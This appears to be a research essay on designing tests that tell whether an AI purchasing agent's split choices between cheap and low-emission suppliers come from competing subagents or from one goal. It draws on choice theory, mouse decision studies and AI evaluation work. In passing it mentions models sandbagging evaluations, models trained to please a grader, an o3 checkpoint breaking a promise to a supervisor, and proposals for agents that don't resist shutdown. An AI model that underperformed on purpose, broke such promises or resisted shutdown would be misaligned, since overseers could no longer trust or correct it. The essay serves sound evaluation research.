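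Arghal and colleagues cite research on sandbagging, in which models deliberately underperform in evaluations. But a model could also do worse in a test for more ordinary reasons, such as a prompt that makes the conversion look unimportant.

The opposite error can occur when an agent is careful in a short test but careless in a long task, as Everitt and colleagues observed with measuring. If the agent converts the units in 80% of test runs but only 40% of real ones, w is 0.5, and it may look as though another goal took over in half of the runs. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than the full task, and they acknowledge that an agent could find the larger task more motivating.

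Success in a test is therefore better evidence about an agent's skill than failure. If the agent converts the units correctly in 80% of runs under any reasonable prompt, it has the skill, whereas a lower rate may reflect a lack of effort. Evaluators can reduce this ambiguity by placing the test inside an ordinary order, with the same tools and a similar amount of text.

If the task states the emissions in tonnes, the evaluator doesn't have to measure whether the agent can convert them. But if the agent then always picks the low-emission supplier, the evaluator still won't know whether it had earlier been unable to do the conversion or had not tried.

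## Reversals that can be predicted in advance

Anyone can attribute some of the purchasing agent's orders to a price subagent and the rest to an emissions subagent after seeing them, so doing this explains little unless it also predicts what the agent will do next. A structured reversal is a change of choice whose direction and circumstances an evaluator can predict before observing it. Coalition models predict several such reversals, but for each one, some unified agent would reverse in the same way.

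### Enough subagents can explain any record

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider someone who picks one option from every menu that can be made from N options. They try to explain the choices with a list of orderings, where each choice must be the best available option according to at least one ordering. They prove that N − 1 orderings are enough to explain any set of choices.

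The proof starts with any option b that the person doesn't pick from the full menu. For every other option a, it uses one ordering that ranks a first and b second, which makes N − 1 orderings. If the person picks some a other than b, the ordering that ranks a first explains the choice. If the person picks b, the menu can't be the full one, so some option x is missing. The ordering that ranks x first has b second, so b is the best available option.

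Suppose the purchasing agent picks the cheap supplier from the full menu of cheap, middle and low-emission suppliers. With the middle supplier as b, the recipe gives the orderings cheap > middle > low-emission and low-emission > middle > cheap. These are the rankings one would expect from a price subagent and an emissions subagent. The agent can choose from three pairs and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. These two subagents can explain all 16 patterns in which the agent doesn't pick the middle supplier from the full menu, and a different pair of subagents can explain the other eight. A single ordering can explain only six of the 24 patterns, one for each possible ordering. With three suppliers, then, no set of choices can count against the claim that there are two subagents, as long as the theorist may decide after each choice which one was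 in control.

Larger sets of options are more informative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options N grows, the proportion of choice patterns explainable by fewer than N − 1 orderings tends to zero. If two orderings explained an agent's choices from a large sample of menus of 20 suppliers, that would be a meaningful finding.

The number of orderings is still a crude measure, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who always picks the second-best option follows a single rule, but explaining their choices among N options takes log₂N orderings, rounded up (three for eight options). If they always pick the median option, explaining their choices takes nearly N orderings when N is large. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a balance between two opposed considerations might explain the median rule better, so two subagents that compromise could look like many. *Rationalizing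 Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies models that combine several utility functions in each choice. Under an extra assumption, it finds that at most five "reasons" are generally needed for every "mistake", so the number of reasons can still grow with the number of inconsistencies.

Reversals are easier to predict when a simple rule determines which ordering applies. In an example that Kalai and colleagues take from Luce and Raiffa, a diner picks chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two orderings explain this, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the reversal. But the diner may have only one goal, a good meal, and the frog's legs may change only the diner's beliefs, by suggesting that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak.

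Another of their examples is a person who does the most moral thing unless that requires too much sacrifice, in which case they do the most selfish thing. A purchasing agent could minimise emissions unless the cleanest supplier costs more than €115,000, in which case it buys from the cheapest. Its reversals would be perfectly predictable and would look like a change of control, but they would come from one rule with a budget limit.

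Evaluators should therefore start with few subagents and penalize each extra one. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule of thumb, an extra parameter has to make the data from n choices √n times likelier, or about 32 times for 1,000 choices. This penalty is probably too small for subagents. A subagent with a fixed ordering adds only one parameter, its share of control, even though the theorist was free to pick its ordering from the 120 possible orderings of five suppliers.

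Predicting new choices is a better test. Chawla and colleagues did this, but their held-out pairs came from the same task as the pairs they fitted. A model of an agent's goals should also predict other kinds of decision. For instance, a model fitted to an agent's choices between suppliers should predict its choices between shipping routes.

### Choices that move together

The company could give the agent four decisions in one episode: a supplier, a shipping route, a type of packaging and a warehouse. Each sets a lower price against lower emissions, and each splits 60/40 in favor of the lower price when the agent faces it alone in a fresh episode. If one goal governs a whole episode and each choice follows it with probability f, independently of the others, then all n choices agree with probability

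$$P(\text{all agree})=f^n+(1-f)^n$$

With f = 0.95 and four choices, this is 81%. If the choices are independent, it is 0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴, or 16%. The 81% doesn't depend on how often each subagent is in control. (To produce the 60/40 split with this error rate, the price subagent has to govern 61% of episodes.)

A few episodes are enough to tell whether one goal governs each episode or the choices are independent. If all four choices agree in eight episodes out of ten, that is about 28,000 times more likely under a single goal per episode than under independent choices. The original count of 60 cheap orders out of 100 was equally likely under both, so it could not distinguish them.

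The evaluator has to decide beforehand which answer to each question serves which goal, because four questions with two answers each can be matched up in eight ways, and one of them may fit the agent's answers by luck. The low-price option should also come first in only half of the questions, so that position bias doesn't look like a stable goal.

But independence is a weak alternative explanation, because all four choices share a transcript. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that placed a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own earlier turn and measured the change in log-odds on a second, distinct question. The earlier answer shifted the later one, although the conversation contained no instruction to be consistent. In each model, the effect depended largely on a single direction in the network's internal activity, which was shared across topics. Removing this direction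 left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of it.

To control for this, the evaluator can fork the transcript after the agent has written its plan and ask each of the four questions in a separate copy, so that no answer can influence another. If the answers still agree 81% of the time, the agreement comes from something before the fork. A drop to 16% would mean that the agreement came from earlier answers influencing later ones.

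The fork shouldn't come too early. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action agents favored as they reasoned, and found that they switched an average of six times before settling on one, typically about halfway through their reasoning. The agents may have switched because they were still working out the situation, not because subagents were competing for control. Before they settled, 68% of their sentences were about reading the state of the world, compared with 29% afterwards.

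Forking also doesn't rule out a unified agent that breaks a tie once and then sticks to the result. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how easily this can happen in a model told to secretly choose one of ten options. The model's later answers were spread across the ten, so it seems that it hadn't chosen yet. When the context contained a particular secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Once the model had made its own choice, its later preference matched that choice in about 99% of branches. The purchasing agent could likewise write "compare emissions first" at random and then follow that plan through all four decisions. Asking it why wouldn't help much because, according to the paper, a later explanation can rationalise a choice without having caused it.

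This rival explanation is more plausible because "weigh cost against emissions" is ambiguous, and an agent that settles on one reading per episode would make choices that agree with each other. The company could remove the ambiguity by telling the agent to pay up to €600 for each tonne saved, and design all four decisions so that the cleaner option costs about €480 extra per tonne saved. A competent unified agent should then pick the cleaner option nearly every time. If all four choices still favour the cheaper option in 60% of episodes, the ambiguity can't be the reason.

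A belief formed early in the episode could still shift the agent's choices. If the agent decides in some episodes that the suppliers' emissions figures are unreliable, all its choices in those episodes will shift towards price. The evaluator can look for such beliefs in the agent's reasoning, or give the agent independently audited figures.

Factual questions are also a useful control. *PICon* (2026) tested persona agents, which are language models told to play a particular person, by repeating introductory questions in new sessions with no shared context. One system had an average consistency score of 0.92 and another only 0.31. If the purchasing agent also invents a different office address in each episode and sticks to it, its choices within an episode may be consistent for the same reason, which has little to do with goals.

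### Small improvements

When two options are nearly tied, a small change to either one should shift a 60/40 split sharply. Suppose that when two suppliers differ only by €1,000 in price, the agent picks the cheaper one 98% of the time. In a Luce model, that €1,000 is worth ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 in log-odds, while the 60/40 split corresponds to only 0.41. If the cheap supplier cuts its price by €1,000, the log-odds rise to 4.30 and the agent picks it 99% of the time. If the low-emission supplier makes the cut instead, the log-odds fall to −3.49 and the agent picks the cheap supplier 3% of the time.

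Strongly partisan subagents that take turns would hardly react to this price change. The price subagent would choose the cheaper supplier whether the other cost €12,000 or €11,000 more, and the emissions subagent would ignore price.

The test is based on the small-improvement argument in philosophy. Suppose someone has no preference between a career as a lawyer and one as a musician. If the two were equally good for that person, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should make them prefer law, but often it doesn't. Joseph Raz took this pattern as a sign that the options can't be compared, while Ruth Chang argues that they can be compared and are "on a par". *Why Not Subagents?* calls the same structure strong incompleteness: an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. No utility function can represent this, because C would need the same utility as both A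 and B.

The table shows how often the agent would pick the cheap supplier under four explanations. Each subagent has only one goal and makes no mistakes. The agent with a noisy exchange rate values a tonne of emissions at €455 on average, with a standard deviation of €100 between runs.

| | Original prices | Cheap supplier cuts €1,000 | Low-emission supplier cuts €1,000 | Low-emission supplier cuts €6,000 | Low-emission supplier cuts €13,000 |
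|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering, near-tie | 60% | 99% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| One goal, noisy exchange rate | 60% | 74% | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Partisan subagents taking turns | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Incomplete preferences, arbitrary 60/40 pick | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

Testing a single small improvement distinguishes a near-tie from partisan subagents, but testing several improvements of increasing size is better because it also reveals the noisy exchange rate. With 100 runs for each €1,000 cut, the difference between 74% and 44% is about four and a half standard errors.

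If the subagents take turns, an evaluator can also predict where the change will come. The price subagent will switch once the low-emission supplier's price falls below €100,000, so the share of cheap orders should stay at 60% and then suddenly drop. A less partisan price subagent that valued a tonne at €200 would switch after a cut of €7,000. The evaluator could estimate each subagent's exchange rate from one set of price cuts and use it to predict what happens when the cheap supplier reduces its emissions instead.

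However, the last two rows are identical. An agent with incomplete preferences might prefer one supplier to another only when that supplier is at least as good on both price and emissions and better on one, and otherwise pick arbitrarily. A small improvement to one supplier then won't settle its choice either, even though the agent needs no subagents to behave this way.

Elliott Thornley has proposed deliberately building agents with such gaps to keep them from resisting shutdown. The agent would have no preference about whether its off button is pressed, but would still prefer better outcomes to worse ones within each case. It should then decline to spend resources on pressing the button or preventing someone else from pressing it. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because any small improvement to one case would give an indifferent agent a reason to bring that case about. Such an agent would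 pass the small-improvement test by design.

Petersen's account of incomplete preferences makes the same prediction. He supposes that each outcome has a score and belongs to a class, and that the agent can compare outcomes only within a class. An improved option replaces the old one as the best in its class, but the choice between classes remains arbitrary.

A language model may have incomplete preferences even if it never answers "no preference", so that answer may be less useful than it seemed earlier for distinguishing incomplete preferences from subagents with complete orderings. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models preferences that left some comparisons undecided. On one task, two models almost never recognised that a comparison couldn't be decided, although they correctly answered every matched comparison that had an answer. Writing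 the preferences in natural language didn't help. The task tested reasoning from stated preferences, and models might do better at reporting their own.

A large discount from the low-emission supplier could also make the agent doubt that supplier's emissions figures, which would hide the effect of the lower price. An agent that doesn't read the new quote carefully will stay at 60/40 whatever its goals are, so the evaluator should ask it to state the prices before it chooses.

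Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar's ladders of improved statements come close to this test, and some of the curves they found were flat. A flat curve near 0% or 100% is unsurprising, because a small improvement can't close a large gap. Curves that stay flat near the middle are the important ones, and anyone with the data could count them. They would be hard to explain as near-ties, because the models almost always answered direct comparisons between the steps correctly.

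### What the agent already holds

To test for a veto committee like Wentworth's, the company can randomly assign the current contract to one supplier and offer the agent a switch to the other. If the price and emissions subagents each have a veto, the agent always keeps the current supplier. A unified agent near a tie, with no bias towards the current contract, picks the cheap supplier 60% of the time, regardless of which supplier has the contract.

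This comparison is of limited use because a very small status-quo bias has almost the same effect as a veto. If keeping the current supplier is worth only €1,000 to the agent, it picks the cheap supplier 99% of the time when that supplier holds the contract and 3% of the time when it doesn't.

Language models often have such a bias. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), models played a choice game that offered a default option at the start. Most of them, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, accepted the default far more often than people did. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was less sensitive than people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which never accepted the default at the start unless it had seen examples from people. These models are now old, but *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that GPT agents reproduced people's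 status quo bias in simulated dialogues with minimal prompting. It also gives preliminary evidence that the complexity of the dialogue matters, so the dialogues should be equally complex whichever supplier holds the contract.

Offering an agent a better alternative can distinguish status quo bias from a veto. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) defines status quo bias as keeping the current option even when an alternative has higher expected utility. A committee whose members can each veto a switch wouldn't keep the current option if the alternative were better for every member. The table shows how often an agent would switch away from the low-emission supplier when that supplier holds the contract.

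| Offer from the cheap supplier | Status quo worth €1,000 | Very strong status-quo bias | Price and emissions vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| €3,000 cheaper | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| €50,000 cheaper | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Original price, emissions cut to 30 tonnes | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last two rows matter most. The emissions subagent vetoes the switch at any price, but has no reason to once the cheap supplier also has lower emissions. In the nudge experiments, models accepted even suboptimal defaults, which looks more like a bias than a veto.

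Whether the agent chose the supplier itself also matters. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tend to stay with their first answer, and attributes this to a drive for self-consistency because the effect depended on the answer being the model's own. If the purchasing agent keeps suppliers it chose but readily replaces ones the company assigned, it is probably defending an earlier answer, since a veto committee would keep both.

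A unified agent can still pass every version of this test. A sensible buyer might have a rule of changing suppliers only if the new one is no worse on either price or emissions. That rule produces the whole veto column of the table. An agent with incomplete preferences produces the same column if it keeps what it has whenever it can't compare two options.

Announcing later trades in advance can separate short-sighted agents from far-sighted ones, but it doesn't reveal whether an agent has subagents. Suppose the agent holds the low-emission contract at €112,000. The company announces that the agent can switch to the cheap supplier now, and that it will later offer the low-emission supplier at €109,000 only if the agent switches. A veto committee that considers one trade at a time refuses the first switch. An agent following Petersen's rule accepts it, because the rule excludes keeping the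 original contract when another plan gets the same supplier for €3,000 less. A committee that plans ahead or has agreed to waive some of its vetoes could also accept.

Finding no path dependence isn't good evidence against a coalition of subagents either, because training may already have made the coalition's preferences complete. People disagree about how likely this is. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker sees no competitive pressure on systems to avoid path dependence, while the other expects optimisation to remove it.

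### Hidden states in mice and language models

The tests so far compare a few choices at a time. If an agent makes many choices in one episode, the evaluator can also look for changes of strategy that last for a while. Neuroscientists have done this with mice, which sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is easy to see.

The traditional explanation for these mistakes is that the mouse has a lapse. On each trial, it ignores what it sees with some fixed probability, independently of the trials before. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, compared this with a hidden Markov model, in which the mouse is always in one of several unobserved states and may move to another after each trial:

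$$P(z_t=k\mid z_{t-1}=j)=A_{jk}$$

$$P(y_t=1\mid x_t,z_t=k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_t\cdot w_k}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the state on trial t, and $A_{jk}$ is the probability of going from state j to state k. The choice $y_t$ is 1 if the mouse goes right and 0 if it goes left. The inputs $x_t$ are the strength and side of the image, a constant, the previous choice and the side of the previous image. Each state has its own weights $w_k$ on these inputs. The second equation is a generalised linear model, or GLM, so the combined model is called a GLM-HMM.

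With one state, this is an ordinary logistic regression. The lapse model is a special case with two states, in which the chance of a lapse is the same whether or not the mouse lapsed on the previous trial. If the mouse lapses on 20% of trials, a run of lapses lasts 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 trials on average. In general, the mouse stays in state k for an average of $1/(1-A_{kk})$ trials.

Ashwood and colleagues fitted these models to 37 mice, each with at least 3,000 trials. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to show which side it was on. Correct answers earned water. For all 37 mice, the three-state model predicted held-out choices better than either the one-state model or the lapse model. On average, it predicted 4.2 percentage points more choices correctly than the one-state model, which predicted 78% correctly.

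For one example mouse, the three-state model's advantage over a one-state model was 0.13 bits per trial. Over 900 test trials, this makes the data about 10³⁵ (2¹¹⁷) times more likely under the three-state model. The mouse was right 90% of the time in its "engaged" state, but only about 60% of the time in the two other states, where it was biased towards one side. Across all the mice, the engaged state typically lasted 24 trials and the biased states 13 and 12. The mouse switched states at least once in 83% of the 90-trial sessions.

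The apparent lapses were therefore mostly part of longer stretches with a different strategy. The usual curve of accuracy against image strength can't show this because it leaves out the order of the trials, so a lapse model and a three-state model can produce exactly the same curve.

Ashwood and colleagues also tested an alternative model in which the weights drift gradually instead of jumping. The three-state model made better predictions for every mouse. The response times are even more useful evidence. They differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice, although the model hadn't used them, and an after-the-fact explanation couldn't guarantee that result.

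The mice presumably wanted water in every state, so these results don't show that they had several goals. Ashwood and colleagues mention exploration, incomplete learning and limits on how much the brain can process as possible explanations. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, argue that rats lapse because they are trying out uncertain actions. When the researchers changed the reward for one action, only the lapses involving that action changed, as their model predicted. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links changes in mice's performance to how alert they are, which, like exploration, can vary in a unified animal.

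For the purchasing agent, the weights in each state would be more informative than the number of states. The company could have it place 90 orders in one episode and use the differences in price and emissions as inputs. If two subagents take turns, one state should have a large weight on price and almost none on emissions, and the other should have the reverse. If the agent just gets careless, both weights should shrink.

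The inputs should also include the previous choice, because an agent that copies its last order will seem to stay in one state. They should include total spending so far, because a unified agent may reasonably care more about price as its budget runs out. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* studies what makes animals switch states, and the same question matters for AI agents. If total spending predicts every switch, one utility function that depends on the remaining budget would explain the switches.

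*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applies hidden Markov models to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, although it studies reliability, not goals. Each language model answered a long series of reading questions in one conversation and a series of programming tasks in another, with all the earlier tasks still in its context. The paper records only whether each answer was correct. It fits hidden Markov models with one to four states to the first 70% of each series and tests them on the rest.

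The evidence for hidden states was very weak. A model with one state best predicted Claude's programming and GPT-5.2's reading. In the other two cases, a model with three states improved the log score by 0.21 and 0.27, which makes the test data about 1.2 and 1.3 times as likely. The corresponding ratio for the example mouse was 10³⁵.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues examine the three states fitted to Claude's reading answers. Claude was right 95%, 66% and 16% of the time in these states, and the probability of staying in the same state from one task to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98. The researchers describe the states as statistical constructs, not internal states of Claude. This caution seems right, because a run of hard questions can show up as a state in a three-state model.

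Their shuffling check supports this interpretation. They put Claude's reading results in random order, which should destroy any lasting states, and fitted the three-state model again. The interval for the reliability estimate hardly changed, widening from 0.218 to 0.228. They also fitted the model to simulated data with no dependence between tasks, and its interval was more than five times as wide as that of a model that assumes independence. Much of the extra uncertainty they attribute to dependence between tasks therefore probably comes from allowing three states.

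A test for goal-switching would need choices between goals instead of right and wrong answers, and many separate episodes instead of one long series. The evaluator could fit the states on some episodes and use them to predict the choices in others. The evaluator could then repeat the procedure with the choices shuffled within each episode, choosing the number of states again each time. If several states still predict better than one after shuffling, the advantage can't come from states that begin and end within an episode. It could still come from a goal that lasts the whole episode, because shuffling wouldn't remove it.

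## Checking the tests on agents whose make-up is known, and against internal evidence

Nearly every test so far has an exception, usually a unified agent that would pass it. Observing more choices of the same kind won't remove these exceptions, because different goals can produce the same choices. An evaluator can measure how often the tests are wrong by running them on agents built with known goals, and can then look inside the network for evidence that the choices don't provide.

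### Goals and errors can trade places

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a single goal. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which contains all the agent's skills and errors. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, the full list of what the agent does in each situation. An observer who knows the whole policy looks for a pair with

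$$p(R)=\pi$$

Any reward function fits the agent's policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. The purchasing agent's orders are therefore compatible with wanting low emissions, wanting high emissions, or wanting nothing.

Favoring simple pairs of planner and reward function does not rule out such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. An empty reward function, paired with a planner that just follows π, takes hardly more code than π itself. So does a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, paired with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Every pair also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite and its planner pursues the opposite of whatever it wants.

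They also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is longer than these, since it has to record which oddities are errors and which are tastes, but this is open to dispute. The artificial pairs contain π, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. If the agent really does pursue a goal with certain habitual errors, describing that goal and those errors may be the shortest program for π. An argument like theirs would also imply that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions. The mirror image is harder to dismiss, because it is only slightly longer than the original, and changing the programming language can alter lengths by more than that difference.

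In *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, someone bids €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark. They may prefer milk, or they may value milk at €30 and dark at €40 but add €10 because the milk is labelled "sweet" and subtract €10 because the dark is labelled "sour". Removing the labels would change the bids in the second case, but that wouldn't prove the original bids were mistaken, since some people may enjoy chocolate more when it is labelled sweet.

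An observer therefore needs assumptions that can't be inferred from the agent's choices. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its goal in some of the tasks. They tested these assumptions in small grid worlds, on simulated agents with known biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence.

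When the method started from a near-optimal planner, acting on the inferred rewards earned 86.4% of the possible reward on average. Without that starting point, it earned 2.6%. Giving the method the goals for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks resulted in 89.5%. Treating a noisy but otherwise unbiased agent as perfectly optimal resulted in only 8.5%.

Modest assumptions can help a lot in practice, at least for simulated agents with one reward function per task. The competence checks rely on similar assumptions. A single-goal instruction makes the goal known if the agent obeys it, and the evaluator assumes that the agent's skills stay the same when the instruction changes.

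A test's assumptions can also lead an evaluator to find what they are looking for when it isn't there. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, studies a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of paying out. Fitting a model of biased learning to an unbiased agent still "recovers" biases. We can see this error only because we know the agent's true make-up, which is a good reason to check tests on such agents.

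### Five agents for a calibration

The following experiment is constructed, and its results are calculated, not measured. All five agents receive the original order and pick the cheap supplier in 60% of runs:

- **Switcher.** A program instructs it to minimise price in 60% of episodes and emissions in the other 40%.
- **Voter.** It follows the majority of three prompted advisers, one each for price, emissions and delivery time. Both suppliers deliver equally fast, so the delivery adviser is nearly indifferent and votes for the cheap one 60% of the time.
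- **Noisy agent.** It has one exchange rate between money and emissions, which makes the cheap supplier better by about €1,000. At temperature 1 it would pick that supplier 98% of the time. The evaluator raises the temperature to 10 for the token that names the supplier.
- **Uninformed agent.** It values low emissions highly, but a program withholds the emissions figures in 60% of episodes, and it then buys on price.
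- **Near-tie agent.** It has one exchange rate, which makes the cheap supplier better by only about €100, and it runs at temperature 1.

The evaluator runs one version of each control on every agent. For the triangle test, the evaluator uses three new suppliers, A, B and C, whose order from best to worst is ABC on price, BCA on emissions and CAB on delivery. For the repeated trial, the evaluator copies each episode after the agent has read its instructions and files, and asks for the order in both copies. The last three columns show how often the agent picks the cheap supplier.

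| | Triangle sum | Both copies agree | Temperature cut tenfold | Emissions figures always supplied | Low-emission supplier cuts €6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switcher | 1.0 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Voter | 2.0 | 52% | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| Noisy agent | below 1 | 52% | 98% | 60% | 13% |
| Uninformed agent | 1.0 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Near-tie agent | below 1 | 52% | 98% | 60% | 0% |

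The uninformed agent matches the switcher in every column but one. Without the competence check, an evaluator would conclude that the uninformed agent has two goals.

### False alarms and misses

The evaluator now has to decide which test result counts as a sign of a coalition. The false-positive rate is the share of unified agents that produce that result, and the false-negative rate is the share of coalitions that don't.

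| Result counted as a sign of a coalition | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle sum clearly above 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Copies agree far more than 52% of the time | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Split survives the lower temperature | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Split survives the supplied figures | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Split survives the price cut | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Split survives both the figures and the price cut | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

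The combination in the last row makes no errors, but only because of which agents are in the set. A sixth agent with incomplete preferences and an arbitrary 60/40 pick would also be mistaken for a switcher after both checks, raising the false-positive rate to one in four. The switcher is unusually easy to detect because a program outside the model draws its goal, so lowering the temperature can't end the switching.

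Three unified agents are also far too few to estimate the false-positive rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Making 20 versions of each agent, with different models and tasks, would give 60 unified agents, and no false alarms among those would lower the upper limit to about 5%. The evaluator should choose the thresholds on one half of the agents and measure the error rates on the other half.

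These rates determine how strongly a positive result indicates a coalition. Suppose the combined test catches 90% of coalitions and wrongly flags 5% of unified agents. A positive result multiplies the odds that an agent is a coalition by 18. If one agent in 20 is a coalition, an agent that tests positive has only a 49% chance of being one.

The table also suggests an order for the tests. After confirming the split under fixed settings, the evaluator should run the competence check, because a lack of information can look like switching in all the other tests. The price cut comes next and removes splits caused by near-ties and noise. Only agents that still split need the forked copies, which can reveal turn-taking, and the triangle test, which can reveal voting. The temperature sweep can come last, since it flags the same agents as the forked copies here and is more likely to miss a switcher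 whose goal depends on token sampling.

### How many runs

For a 60/40 split, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{n}}$$

which is 0.09 at 30 runs and 0.05 at 100. After 30 runs, the 95% range stretches from 42% to 78%, so the evaluator can't even be sure which supplier the agent picks more often.

An evaluator needs about 3.8/d² runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two shares near 60%, at the 5% significance level. That is about 40 runs for a difference of 30 percentage points, 95 for 20 points and 380 for 10 points. Thirty runs per condition are enough to detect the noisy agent's drop from 60% to 13%.

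It takes more runs to show that a split survives. With 100 runs per condition, the difference between two shares has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a real shift of ten points could go undetected. Narrowing the margin to five points takes about 740 runs per condition. If the rival explanation predicts a large drop, 100 runs are enough to reject it, but not to show that the price had no effect.

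The sample size is the number of episodes. If a switcher makes four choices in each of 30 episodes, the evaluator has 120 answers but only 30 draws of the goal. Treating the answers as independent would understate the standard error by half.

### Many triples, and predictions on file

Five suppliers form ten triples. If an evaluator tests each at the 5% level and the tests are independent, a unified agent on the boundary of the triangle inequality has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the evaluator tests each triple at the 0.5% level. The correction remains valid when triples share pairs, as they do here. Comparing two shares at the stricter level requires about 70% more runs.

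Holm's version can detect more violations from the same data. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.003, 0.0052 and 0.02, the evaluator accepts one violation under Bonferroni and two under Holm. Neither method is practical for the 19,600 triples that 50 items produce. With that many, the evaluator would do better to compute one overall measure and compare it with simulated data, or to pick a few triples beforehand.

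Choosing beforehand works only if the choice is recorded. Before the first test run, the evaluator should write down which answer serves which goal, how many runs there will be, which runs to discard and what result each explanation predicts. For a suspected switcher, the evaluator might predict that 50 to 70 of 100 orders will go to the initially cheaper supplier once the figures are supplied. The prediction might be the same after a €6,000 cut in the low-emission supplier's price, but fewer than 10 after a €13,000 cut, which would make the low-emission supplier the cheaper one. A real 60/40 switcher would fall in the 50-to-70 range about 97% of the time. In the calibration, whoever runs the tests shouldn't know which agent is which.

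### Models trained towards a known target

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a calibration of this kind at Apollo Research and OpenAI, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please OpenAI's leadership, and one to please the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. Each copy had only one target, so the experiment tests whether a method can identify a goal, but not whether it can detect switching between goals.

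To measure whom models were trying to please, researchers trained them further on invented documents about what an authority prefers, such as one way of writing Python lists over another. Their first measure failed because the models shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The written reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style and concluded that the leadership would want to comply.

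The improved measure sets two authorities against each other. In one version of the model, the documents say that the grader G prefers style f and a rival D prefers the opposite. In the other version, the preferences are swapped. If R is how often the model uses style f, the gap is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

On short Python tasks, the grader-trained model showed a gap of 81 percentage points in favor of the grader over the user. Across three models, four sets of tasks and three rivals, the averaged gap pointed to the right target in 33 of 36 comparisons. All three misses involved the user-trained model, which leaned slightly towards the grader.

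Højmark and colleagues blame that model's training, not the measure. They have some independent evidence, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and separate checks showed that the user-trained model had learned its target least well. They may be right, but a calibration is much less useful if the evaluator can excuse misses after seeing them. It would be better to decide beforehand how well a model must have learned its target to be included.

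This measure alone would not reveal a switcher. A switcher that pleased the grader in 60% of runs and the user in 40% would have a gap of 20 points, as would a unified model with a weak preference for the grader. But Højmark and colleagues used three style features, and the documents could teach opposing preferences about all three at once. A switcher would follow the same authority on all three features within a program. If a model instead chose independently for each feature, following the grader 60% of the time, it would follow the same authority on all three in only 28% of programs.

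Their main results also show how one goal can look like two. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool. It broke the promise in 87% of runs after reading documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and in 9% after reading the reverse. A single goal of pleasing the grader, combined with different beliefs about what the grader rewards, explains both results, but an observer who didn't know about the documents might infer two rival goals, honesty and finishing tasks.

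Deliberately trained models may also be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang and Bau, 2026) re-examined two published collections of such models and found that chat quality and the naturalness of the written reasoning deteriorated substantially across training methods. Measures of this damage predicted how well interpretability methods recovered the planted behaviour. Before trusting the error rates, an evaluator should therefore check that the built agents still write and reason like the model they came from.

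### Subagents as probability distributions

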